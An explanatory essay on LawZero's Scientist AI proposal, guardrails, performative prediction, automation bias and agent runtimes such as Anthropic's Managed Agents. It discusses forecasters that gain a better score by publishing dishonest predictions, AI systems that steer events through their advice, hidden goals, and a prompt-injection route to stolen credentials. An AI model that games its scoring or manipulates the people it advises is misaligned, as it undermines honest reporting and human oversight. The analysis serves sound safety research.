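The Scientist AI is a proposal from LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio created to develop it. LawZero wants to train a system that is unlikely to develop preferences, whereas earlier oracle research sought to contain a finished system. The system's central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with a language model, whose probabilities describe which words are likely to come next.

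The Predictor, written Q, is a neural network trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior:

Q(y | x) ≈ Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

P₀ is the prior, a set of starting probabilities that favours causal explanations with short descriptions. Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n observations. Computing the posterior exactly is intractable, so the network can only approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior "honest" in the technical sense that its answers, which can still be wrong, depend on the prior and the data and not on the effects the answers would have.

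Before training, a step called contextualization sorts every record into one of two kinds. A factual observation is a direct measurement, a proven statement, or the output of a computation. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a named source said something at a particular time and place. In the pharmacy, a barcode scan of arriving vials is a factual observation. An email promising delivery on Thursday becomes "the wholesaler wrote on Monday that delivery would come on Thursday", which is true even if the delivery never comes.

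The truth of the wholesaler's promise becomes a latent variable, which the Predictor has to infer. A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for a record, and the design requires one of them to be that the claim is true. One fact, such as a shortage at the depot, could explain several emails and late vans at once. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect training to favour explanations based on facts over imitation of what people write. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would learn to repeat the claims, whereas the sorted records would mainly be evidence about the people making them.

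Sorting the data should keep the Predictor from picking up human goals by imitation. LawZero also requires consequence-invariant training to keep the Predictor from picking up goals through reward. This means that the training objective, the update rule and the choice between saved versions of the network may not favour a Predictor because of the consequences of using its answers.

Suppose a developer had two versions of the pharmacy's forecaster and kept the one whose forecasts came closer to the next month's sales. Pharmacists order according to the forecast, and sales cannot exceed stock, so a low forecast can cause the low sales it predicts. Choosing a version this way could reward a forecaster for influencing sales. Under LawZero's rule, the developer would have to choose using only the fixed dataset. The developer could later add the month's sales to a larger dataset, as ordinary records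 for a new training run.

Bengio and colleagues make the rule precise with a relabelling σ that rearranges the future while preserving the prior and leaving the past alone. Training is consequence-invariant if

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

where ν gives the probability that training moves from one Predictor to the next. If training favoured one of two equally likely futures, swapping them would change which Predictors it favoured, and the equation would fail.

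In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the released forecast shifts the odds. A Predictor that satisfies the symmetry cannot steer the number towards +5 from every starting point, because any pull towards +5 comes with an equal pull towards −5. The protection is incomplete, because the Predictor can still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The rule applies to the training process and not to every network along the way, so a partly trained Predictor can break the symmetry through lopsided errors.

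### One pharmacy query, from question to release

The Predictor only returns probabilities. LawZero places any agency the system needs in a scaffold, code that serves as a runtime. The scaffold queries the Predictor, can call search tools or databases, and decides whether to release an answer. It must make these choices under explicit criteria that people can audit.

Before releasing an answer q, the scaffold applies a guardrail. The designers specify a harmful event H, and the Predictor estimates how likely H would be with and without the release:

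Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(release nothing))

Here c is the context, and logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)) converts a probability into log-odds. As in Ortega and colleagues' formula, the do operator marks an intervention, so the Predictor can estimate the effects of an answer without treating the answer as evidence about the past. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold returns "no prediction".

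Suppose a pharmacist wants to know whether the hospital can skip this week's antibiotic order. With invented figures, the query would run like this:

1. The pharmacist enters the statement "the wards will have enough vials until the next delivery". The context contains the latest stock count and the condition that the pharmacy orders nothing this week.
2. The Explainer proposes a relevant hidden fact, an outbreak on the wards. The Predictor gives an outbreak a probability of 10%. It gives the statement a probability of 79% with an outbreak and 99% without one, so q = 0.1 × 0.79 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.97.
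3. The designers have defined H as a patient missing a prescribed dose. If the scaffold releases the answer, the pharmacist will probably skip the order, and the Predictor puts H at 2%. If the scaffold releases nothing, the pharmacist will probably order as usual, and the Predictor puts H at 0.5%.
4. Δ = ln(0.02 / 0.98) − ln(0.005 / 0.995) = 1.40, so releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about four. With α set at 1, the scaffold returns "no prediction".

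The scaffold withheld a well-calibrated answer because of what the pharmacist would probably do with it. The guardrail counts only added risk, so if an ordinary order already left a 1.5% chance of a missed dose, Δ would be 0.29 and the pharmacist would see the 97%. LawZero's own example is a more obvious danger, a recipe for a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the recipe a 55% chance of working, but the estimated chance that releasing this figure would cause harm is 30%, so the scaffold withholds the figure.

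A pharmacist who gets no warning of a shortage may order too little, so releasing nothing may not be the cautious choice that the comparison assumes it is. Bengio and colleagues accept that the threshold needs separate analysis wherever releasing nothing has its own risks.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so a Predictor that consistently underestimated harm could get past it. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, compared with never answering. They calculate this increase with the ideal posterior Pₙ, because the true probabilities are unknown.

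Their main safety result, Theorem 5.26, limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. It sorts all possible Predictors into bands according to their loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the posterior overall. Two quantities then determine the bound:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

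At every training step t,

νₜ{Q is dangerous} ≤ C_bad × R_shell

where νₜ is the probability distribution over the Predictors that training could have produced by step t. The proof is short. The dangerous share of every band is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average across the bands cannot be higher. If one Predictor in a billion were dangerous in the worst band, and training could multiply that share by no more than 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can compute either quantity directly in practice.

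### Whether the premises hold

Bengio and colleagues expect dangerous Predictors to be rare because the harms they consider would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical turns for each of 100 users for the harm to occur. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio (2025) makes a similar argument about Go in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. If one move in a hundred is good, the probability that random play produces 100 good moves in a row is 10⁻²⁰⁰.

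The first figure is so small mostly because it treats errors as independent, an assumption the theorem does not make. All of a network's answers depend on the same weights, so one bad generalisation, such as mistaking withdrawn users for calm ones, could cause thousands of errors together. According to an appendix to the 2026 paper, the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors follow directions in which many networks have similar losses.

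The argument also applies only to harms that a single mistake is unlikely to cause. One overoptimistic forecast could cause the missed dose in the pharmacy query, so the argument does not apply there. The guardrail might still catch the forecast, but we would have no reason to expect R_shell to be small.

Go also shows that rarity alone does not stop training from finding something. Winning strategies are extremely rare among random ones, yet programs that learn from winning and losing find them because the results steer training towards them. Consequence-invariant training should not be steered towards harm in this way. It still favours some networks over others in the same band because of features such as gradients and the curvature of the loss, and those features could happen to correlate with danger. Even if R_shell were one in a billion, a C_bad of a billion would make the bound useless.

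Bengio and colleagues argue that such a strong accidental correlation is unlikely and suggest how to look for one. Researchers could take networks with similar losses and test whether the features visible to training predict a stand-in for danger. They could also search narrow bands of loss for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

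A simpler result does not need the assumption about C_bad. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor becomes safe in the limit. This result does not cover a network whose training stops earlier. Someone also has to show that the guardrail is adequate over a whole period of use. If 52 weekly answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.09, and the increases added up, each answer would stay below a threshold of 0.1, but together they would multiply the odds of harm by more than 100.

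Contextualization is the least developed part of the design. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting must achieve but do not give a complete algorithm. Even a pharmacy has borderline records. A stock count that a technician types in, for example, could be a measurement or a claim, and treating it as a fact risks training on a typing error. The design treats doubtful records as claims, which is safer but leaves fewer confirmed facts to learn from.

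The Predictor has few confirmed facts to learn from, so it must learn what most factual statements mean indirectly, through latent variables. "The wards have enough vials" could come to mean "staff would say that the wards have enough vials". When an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named this kind of change in meaning, which he considers unlikely but cannot rule out. Researchers could test for it by checking whether the Predictor's answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations, and matched pairs of facts and attributed claims.

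A network may also contain knowledge that does not appear in its answers. The Scientist AI only partly solves the problem of extracting this knowledge, which researchers call "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio argues that, with enough data and computation, people could trust the Predictor's confident answers. The Predictor might still give an uncertain answer about something the network had the information to work out.

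### What the safety argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues confine their argument to hidden goals that arise in the Predictor itself. They exclude:

- agents built on top of the Predictor, and systems in which several Predictors interact
- deliberate misuse by people
- honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation
- hazards that the posterior fails to recognise because the dataset lacks the evidence
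- a prior or dataset that someone has engineered to cause harm
- adversarial queries, including prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the system reads)

The designers also have to choose H, because the theorem doesn't specify what counts as harm. The exclusion of agents affects one of LawZero's main intended uses for the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a guardrail that would block harmful actions by other companies' AI systems. The combined system can be an agent even though the Predictor is not. The bound would then cover hidden goals in the Predictor but not the safety of the agent it checks.

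### What people gain and lose by keeping the authority to act

For many tasks, people need only an answer. Fornasiere and colleagues give examples such as estimating whether a drug will treat a disease, whether a spacecraft will reach orbit and whether a piece of code poses a security risk. Drexler uses translation as an example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe. A hospital could use a bounded service to compare suppliers before an annual contract or to check a prescription for interactions. In these cases, an AI that cannot act is nearly as useful as one that can, because a person has time to read the answer and act on it.

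Human involvement lowers performance more when there are too many decisions for people to review. A pharmacist can check one antibiotic order a week, but no team could carefully check every order in an operation the size of Alibaba's. Human involvement does not always lower performance, though, as Baek and colleagues' classroom experiment showed.

A bounded service also cannot learn by acting, since someone else has to place any order that tests demand. The Scientist AI is more restricted, because the results of its forecasts cannot affect the training run that produced it. Its forecasts can respond to new stock counts included as context in the next query, but only a later training run can update the network's weights using those counts.

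LawZero may also restrict what the public can ask. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version could be safe if users could ask only for facts, not for predictions of how agents would behave. That would rule out asking what an expert pharmacist would order. It could also rule out some forecasts of ward demand, because demand depends on what doctors prescribe.

LawZero has yet to show how well the design works in practice. The 2026 paper contains proofs and informal arguments but no experiments, and none of LawZero's accompanying accounts reports measured results for a trained Predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. Bengio and colleagues argue that the design can in principle retain all the predictive power of a language model, but they have not tested this. The design calls for training from random weights,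 so LawZero cannot convert an existing language model into the final system. Fine-tuning one on sorted data could still provide early evidence about the method.

### Whether agents would outcompete services

Even if a Predictor works, organisations may prefer systems that act. Gwern Branwen made this objection in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents do not have to wait for people to carry out their recommendations and can improve their predictions by choosing which data to collect and which computations to run. In the pharmacy, an agent could reorder within seconds of a failed delivery, and could place slightly larger orders to find out how much the wards need.

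Drexler replies that AI creates value by providing services, and that general agents would offer no compelling advantage over a broad enough collection of them. He also argues that competition gives organisations little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, and that effective human oversight adds value to design work. This reply is more convincing for strategy than for routine work. A hospital loses little by having people choose its suppliers once a year, but it could save a lot of staff time by automating thousands of small orders. Coding agents such as Codex already automate many routine actions. Even if services can do everything the wider economy needs, an individual may still want an agent that earns money without supervision.

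Bengio and colleagues respond by separating the Predictor, which must stay honest, from the scaffold that takes actions. The scaffold can search databases, run code and gather information while the Predictor's training remains consequence-invariant. Tool results may enter the Predictor only as context for a query, and only after being sorted like any other data. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, its training must reward better predictions, not effects on the world.

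This reply recovers some of the advantages of agents, such as choosing what to look up, but not the ability to learn from the effects of actions. Training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure that the design is supposed to remove. If a hospital pharmacy let the scaffold place orders after a guardrail check, it would gain speed, but it would be using a Cartesian agent with an unusual predictor inside it instead of a bounded service. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such agents to future work.

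## How a system that only advises can still steer events

A system that can only give advice can still control what happens, although the case for a bounded service assumes otherwise. If a pharmacist places every order a program recommends, unchanged, the wholesaler receives the same orders it would if the program had its own login. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes this as control that leaks through recommendations. It can happen even if the pharmacist doesn't follow every recommendation. A program that lists three suppliers has ruled out a fourth, even if the pharmacist chooses freely among the three.

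### An adviser whose advice is always followed

The pharmacist can still refuse, though this matters only if some recommendation would prompt a refusal. The adviser may also differ from an agent in how it chooses its recommendations. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Suppose the pharmacist starts ordering half of whatever the program recommends, and the program's input includes this fact. A program that reports how many vials the wards need still recommends 280, while one that aims for full shelves recommends 560 so that 280 arrive. By this test, the second program is an agent even though the pharmacist places the order.

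Kenton and colleagues add that whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether the test includes the process that created it. A thermostat will not adapt if someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Similarly, a forecaster with fixed weights may keep recommending 280 after the pharmacist starts halving its figures. If the developer then trains it further on how full the shelves were, training will push the figure towards 560. The forecaster and its training process together count as an agent, even though the forecaster still has no login.

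In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue that language models lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects of their actions. They warn that closing the loop could create a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world. If an adviser's advice is always followed, its outputs reliably have effects, and training it on the results would close the loop.

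### When a forecast changes the outcome

A forecast can steer events even if it recommends nothing. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

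Suppose a national service publishes the probability p that an antibiotic will run short next month. Hospitals that see a high figure hoard the drug, so the true probability becomes q = 0.2 + 0.6p. The only forecast that remains true after publication is 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the developer scores forecasts by squared error, counting a shortage as 1 and no shortage as 0, the expected error is

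(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew q.

| Published forecast p | True probability q | Error from misreporting | Remaining uncertainty | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.014 | 0.218 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
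| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast scores worse than any other. Publishing 0 or 1 misstates the probability by 20 percentage points, but it also makes the outcome easier to predict, which improves the score more than the error worsens it. Forecasts of 0 and 1 score equally well, although a forecast of 1 leads to four times as many shortages.

The distortion is smaller when people react less to the forecast. If the true probability were 0.18 + 0.1p, where p is the forecast, the honest forecast would be 20% and the best-scoring one about 16%. But if each extra percentage point in the forecast adds more than half a point to the true probability, the best-scoring forecast is always 0% or 100%.

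Whether a forecaster learns to exploit this depends on how the developer uses the results. Suppose the service publishes a forecast of 0%, observes shortages 20% of the time, publishes 20%, observes 32%, and so on. Each round closes 40% of the remaining distance to 50%. Perdomo and colleagues call the end point performatively stable, because retraining on the results no longer changes the forecast. They prove that retraining reaches such a point if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and the world does not react too strongly to the forecast. A developer who instead publishes several forecasts and keeps the one with the lowest error will choose 0% or 100%, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively optimal.

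Retraining makes the forecast accurate, but publishing it still does harm. Shortages are two and a half times as common when the service publishes the accurate forecast of 50% as when it publishes 0%.

### What better scoring can fix

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this guarantee fails when forecasts can affect the outcome. For every strictly proper rule, there are situations with exactly one honest forecast in which a different forecast scores better. If the world's reaction to forecasts is a random smooth function from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that rule out an outcome completely.

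If there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired. However, the rule has to weight accuracy much more heavily at some probabilities than at others. By Oesterheld and colleagues' formula, keeping the shortage forecast within one percentage point of the truth would require weighting accuracy near 67% about 150 times as heavily as accuracy near 50%. A network trained with such a rule might predict probabilities near 50% poorly.

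With three or more outcomes, such as no shortage, a mild one and a severe one, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. They also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes, scoring forecasts with a version of squared error. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, which is substantial for a probability forecast. These were toy cases in which the world reacted linearly to the forecast, so the average is a poor guide to any particular real market. For two outcomes, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) offers a more hopeful result, a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model that includes audits.

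Even a perfectly honest forecaster may have more than one correct forecast to choose from. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be correct, so a system that picks one is also picking how likely the run is.

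### Asking questions that the answer cannot affect

Another approach is the counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. On a small, random share of questions, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. The oracle receives a reward only for these hidden answers, so its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer, and it gains nothing by manipulating the people who read the others.

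This approach makes published forecasts less accurate. If publishing no forecast has the same effect as publishing 0%, the oracle would answer 20%, but publishing that figure would raise the true probability to 32%. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the problem by training a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error went to zero only for answers that nobody read. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

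People sometimes want a warning to be inaccurate in this way. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition in time to prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) similarly argues that someone who asks an oracle about future risks wants predictions that people will prevent from coming true. A counterfactual oracle suits such questions, but people have to let events unfold in the cases where its answer stays hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an oracle can give useful answers about whether a treatment works only if doctors try the treatment in those cases.

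A forecaster can also give a separate prediction for each action people might take. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, illustrate this with Covid-19. Suppose a forecast of many cases leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents them. If the forecast is for few cases, the government does nothing and cases rise. Either forecast would be wrong, but the forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it. This works if the forecast affects the number of cases only through the government's decision, and no hidden factor influences both the decision and the cases.

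The scoring problem remains with conditional forecasts, because the forecaster can still influence which action people take, and only the forecast for that action can be checked. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail here too. When a decision-maker acts on the forecast, one of their solutions is to combine a proper scoring rule with a score for how well the decision turns out for the decision-maker, so that the forecaster does best by being both accurate and useful.

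LawZero's Scientist AI relies instead on consequence-invariant training, which never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. A common objection is that a forecast made as if it had no effect will be less accurate once people use it, as happened with the counterfactual oracle. Bengio and colleagues reply that their Predictor can account for its own influence. The scaffold could query it for the probability of a shortage if the service publishes 20%, and get 32%. By trying other figures, the scaffold would find that publishing 50% gives a predicted probability of 50%. If several figures match in this way, the scaffold chooses among them under its audited criteria, and if none does, it can choose the one with the smallest mismatch.

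This answers the objection in principle, as long as the Predictor can learn from its fixed dataset how people react to forecasts. It also moves a decision into the scaffold. In the bank example, a rule for choosing between 10%, 60% and 90% is a policy on whether the bank survives, so the people who write the rule exercise control. The guardrail could also make the service withhold an honest forecast. If the designers count a shortage as harm, publishing 50% instead of nothing raises the log-odds of harm by ln(0.5 / 0.5) − ln(0.2 / 0.8) = 1.39, which exceeds the threshold of 1 from the earlier pharmacy query.

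### How people respond to wrong advice

How much an adviser controls also depends on how readily people accept its output. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the standard account of this problem in *Humans and Automation*. They called relying on automation too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse". Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A pharmacist makes an error of commission by ordering unneeded vials on the program's advice, and an error of omission by missing an outbreak because the program did not flag it.

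The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured how wrong advice affected specialists. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings, as usually reported | Correct readings when the suggestion was wrong | Drop in percentage points |
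|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The researchers chose the suggestions themselves, so the experiment measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product would mislead them. Still, even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

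*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice raised the chance of an accurate decision tenfold, while wrong advice reduced accuracy below baseline. The tenfold figure is probably an odds ratio, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less.

Results for language models are more mixed. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a state-of-the-art model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real consultations, found no sign that physicians copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's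 help from those of physicians who did not. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans also did not differ significantly between the two groups. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show how many wrong assessments the physicians would have caught.

People can also underuse good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which GPT-4 performed well alone on written cases, but access to it did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning.

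### Persuasion in personal decisions

Outside medicine, people ask chatbots for advice that no expert reviews. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 UK residents to different versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

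Giving the model personal information about the participant raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. More than 60% of participants followed advice that an automated grader rated as high-stakes. All of them knew the advice came from a language model, and the researchers had told them to treat it with caution. In the longer term, the advice did not improve well-being any more than chatting about hobbies did.

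The trial relied on participants' own reports. It also screened out harmful messages, although only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful. It therefore shows that a single conversation with a chatbot can influence what people do, but not that people would follow harmful advice as readily.

### What reduces overreliance

In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of very experienced radiologists too, but by 23 percentage points less than that of inexperienced ones. Luettgau and colleagues' results suggest that a general warning does not stop people from following advice, although the trial had no unwarned group for comparison. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations of the AI's output do not reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

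The same review reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check, which suggests that easier checks could reduce deference. A pharmacy program could show the latest shelf count and last delivery date next to each recommendation, so the pharmacist can verify the inputs in seconds. Training may also help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from language models when they are also trained to use AI.

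Developers can also make the adviser less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Stanford University (2026) reports that researchers there have modified models to do this, and that even instructing a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. A more critical model may flatter users less, but they could still trust its mistakes.

### What people secure by keeping the authority to act

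If only the pharmacist can place orders, no order goes out while the pharmacist is away, however persuasive the program is. The program cannot place hundreds of orders overnight or split one in two to stay under a spending limit. This protection does not depend on the pharmacist's skill.

Protection against bad advice depends on the pharmacist's skill, because the pharmacist has to reject wrong recommendations at a higher rate than right ones. A pharmacist who rejects one recommendation in ten at random blocks a tenth of the good orders along with a tenth of the bad ones. To do better, the pharmacist needs independent information, such as a shelf count or a call from the infection-control team, as well as enough time to use it and enough authority to refuse. Without these, the hospital can still stop an order but has little reason to expect that the orders it stops will be the bad ones.

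However, good judgement in each hospital does not prevent hoarding. A pharmacist who stocks up after seeing a 50% shortage forecast may be acting sensibly for the hospital's patients, but if hundreds of pharmacists do the same, they cause the shortages that the forecast predicted. Preventing this requires decisions outside the individual hospital about what the service publishes, how the developer scores the forecaster and whether anyone rations the drug.

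## Cartesian agents: how the runtime changes what a model can do

A pharmacist who approves every order limits the harm an ordering system can do, but also limits how much work it can do. A Cartesian agent removes the limit on work by letting a runtime carry out what the model writes. The runtime determines what the model reads, which tools it has and whether it gets a second attempt. On one public leaderboard, the same model scored twice as high in one runtime as in another. In other recent comparisons, the choice of runtime made almost no difference, so the variation in the size of the effect needs explaining.

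### Why this design works so quickly

Language models learn from text, much of which people wrote while trying to get something done. A bug report with its fix, or a hospital's procedure for late supply deliveries, records what worked after people had tried other things. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* argues that a model trained to predict such text starts with the results of human control and doesn't have to repeat the trial and error. It can learn from pharmacy manuals to try a second wholesaler when the first delivers too little. A system that learned only from its own orders might go through many shortages before learning this.

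Tools take over work that models do unreliably. A model can calculate the cost of an order for 37 medicines by writing a short program for the runtime to execute, so ordinary software does the arithmetic. A search tool supplies prices that changed after training, and automatic tests can check the result.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a model that built such tools itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. When GPT-6 Astra could run code while playing a maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, added others to handle guards and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

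### What has to go into the input

The drawback is that the model can respond only to what the runtime writes into its input. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, express this as

a ~ π(· | c(s))

where s is the agent's full state, including any stored memory, c(s) is the part that the runtime shows the model, and π gives the model's probability of choosing each action a. If two different states produce the same c(s), the model has the same probability of each action in both.

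If the pharmacy's runtime reports only that an order went out three days ago, a late delivery and a lost one look identical to the model. A better model may estimate the odds of each more accurately, but it can't determine which has happened unless the runtime lets it request more information. The runtime in Baek and colleagues' trial avoided this problem by also reporting the stock level.

How the information reaches the model can matter too. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on a bank's conduct rules in five runtimes, with 156 cases for each combination of model and runtime. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the runtime included a reviewer, but 82.1% when the model had to search for the policy. It ranked first of the four with the reviewer and last with the search, although the models were close enough that the exact ranks are uncertain.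 The choice of runtime made no detectable difference for another model, deepseek-v4.1-flash.

Putting everything into the input doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the model more irrelevant material to deal with. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from fifteen to two and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

Someone therefore has to choose what the model sees. Paul (2026) points out in *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* that engineers still make this choice by hand, and tries to have software learn to make it instead. The software picked from 729 combinations of settings, such as prompt style, memory policy and number of checks. Its results did not improve over four runs of 60 attempts each, but 60 attempts are far too few to explore 729 combinations.

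### How Managed Agents divides the work

Managed Agents, a service that runs long tasks on Anthropic's own infrastructure, shows how a production runtime handles memory, tools and failures. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, published in April 2026, divides the system into three parts:

- The session is a log of everything that has happened. The system can add to it but not rewrite it.
- The harness is the loop that calls the Claude model and passes on its tool calls.
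- The sandbox is an isolated environment in which Claude can run code and edit files.

An earlier version kept all three in one container, a self-contained computing environment. If the container failed, the session was lost. Code that Claude wrote also ran in the same container as the credentials for outside services, so an attacker who planted instructions in a document only had to get Claude to read its own environment to obtain them.

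In the new version, a pharmacy's order would go through these steps:

1. The harness reads the waiting request from the session log and calls Claude. No sandbox exists yet.
2. Claude asks to run a program that compares stock with recent demand. The harness sends the request as a tool name and an input, and the system starts a sandbox to run the program. The result comes back as text.
3. Claude calls the ordering tool. A separate proxy fetches the wholesaler's password from a vault and makes the call, so neither the sandbox nor the harness ever holds the password.
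4. The harness records each event in the log as it happens and decides which events to include in Claude's next input.

If the sandbox crashes, the harness reports the failure to Claude as a tool error, and Claude decides whether to try again in a new sandbox. If the harness crashes, a new harness reads the log and resumes from the last recorded event without a decision from Claude. But if the harness crashed after the wholesaler had accepted an order and before the log recorded it, the new harness might place the order again, unless the ordering tool recognised the repeated request.

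The log also makes leaving something out of the input less harmful. A runtime that shortens a long history may discard a detail the model needs later. In Managed Agents, the full record stays in the log and the harness can retrieve any part of it, although something still has to determine which part is relevant.

In the earlier version, every session had to wait for its container to start, even if it never ran any code. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) reports that removing this wait cut the time before the first word of a response by about 60% in the median case and by over 90% in the slowest cases. These figures don't measure whether the agent does the task better.

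Anthropic calls Claude and the harness together the "brain", and the sandboxes and tools the "hands". The division that defines a Cartesian agent, between model and runtime, separates Claude from the harness and so falls within Anthropic's "brain". Separating the brain from the hands changes which parts fail together and which can reach the credentials. It does not in itself move any control function into the model, since the harness still assembles the input and runs the loop.

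### Three models in three runtimes

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a runtime can change a model's score. They gave three models the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems in which automatic tests judge each repair. Every combination of model and runtime attempted the tasks twice, with a limit of 50 steps per task. The runtimes were:

- **Minimal.** It added every past step to the input, described all the tools at length and did not retry failed tool calls.
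- **Improved.** It summarised older steps and retrieved the relevant ones, offered fewer tools, reported errors in a structured form and made up to three attempts at a failed call.
- **Full.** It also had the agent check its work at each step, watched for repeated actions and contradictions, and could return to an earlier checkpoint when something went wrong.

| Tasks solved (%), average of two runs | Minimal | Improved | Full | Range across runtimes |
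|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 8.5 |
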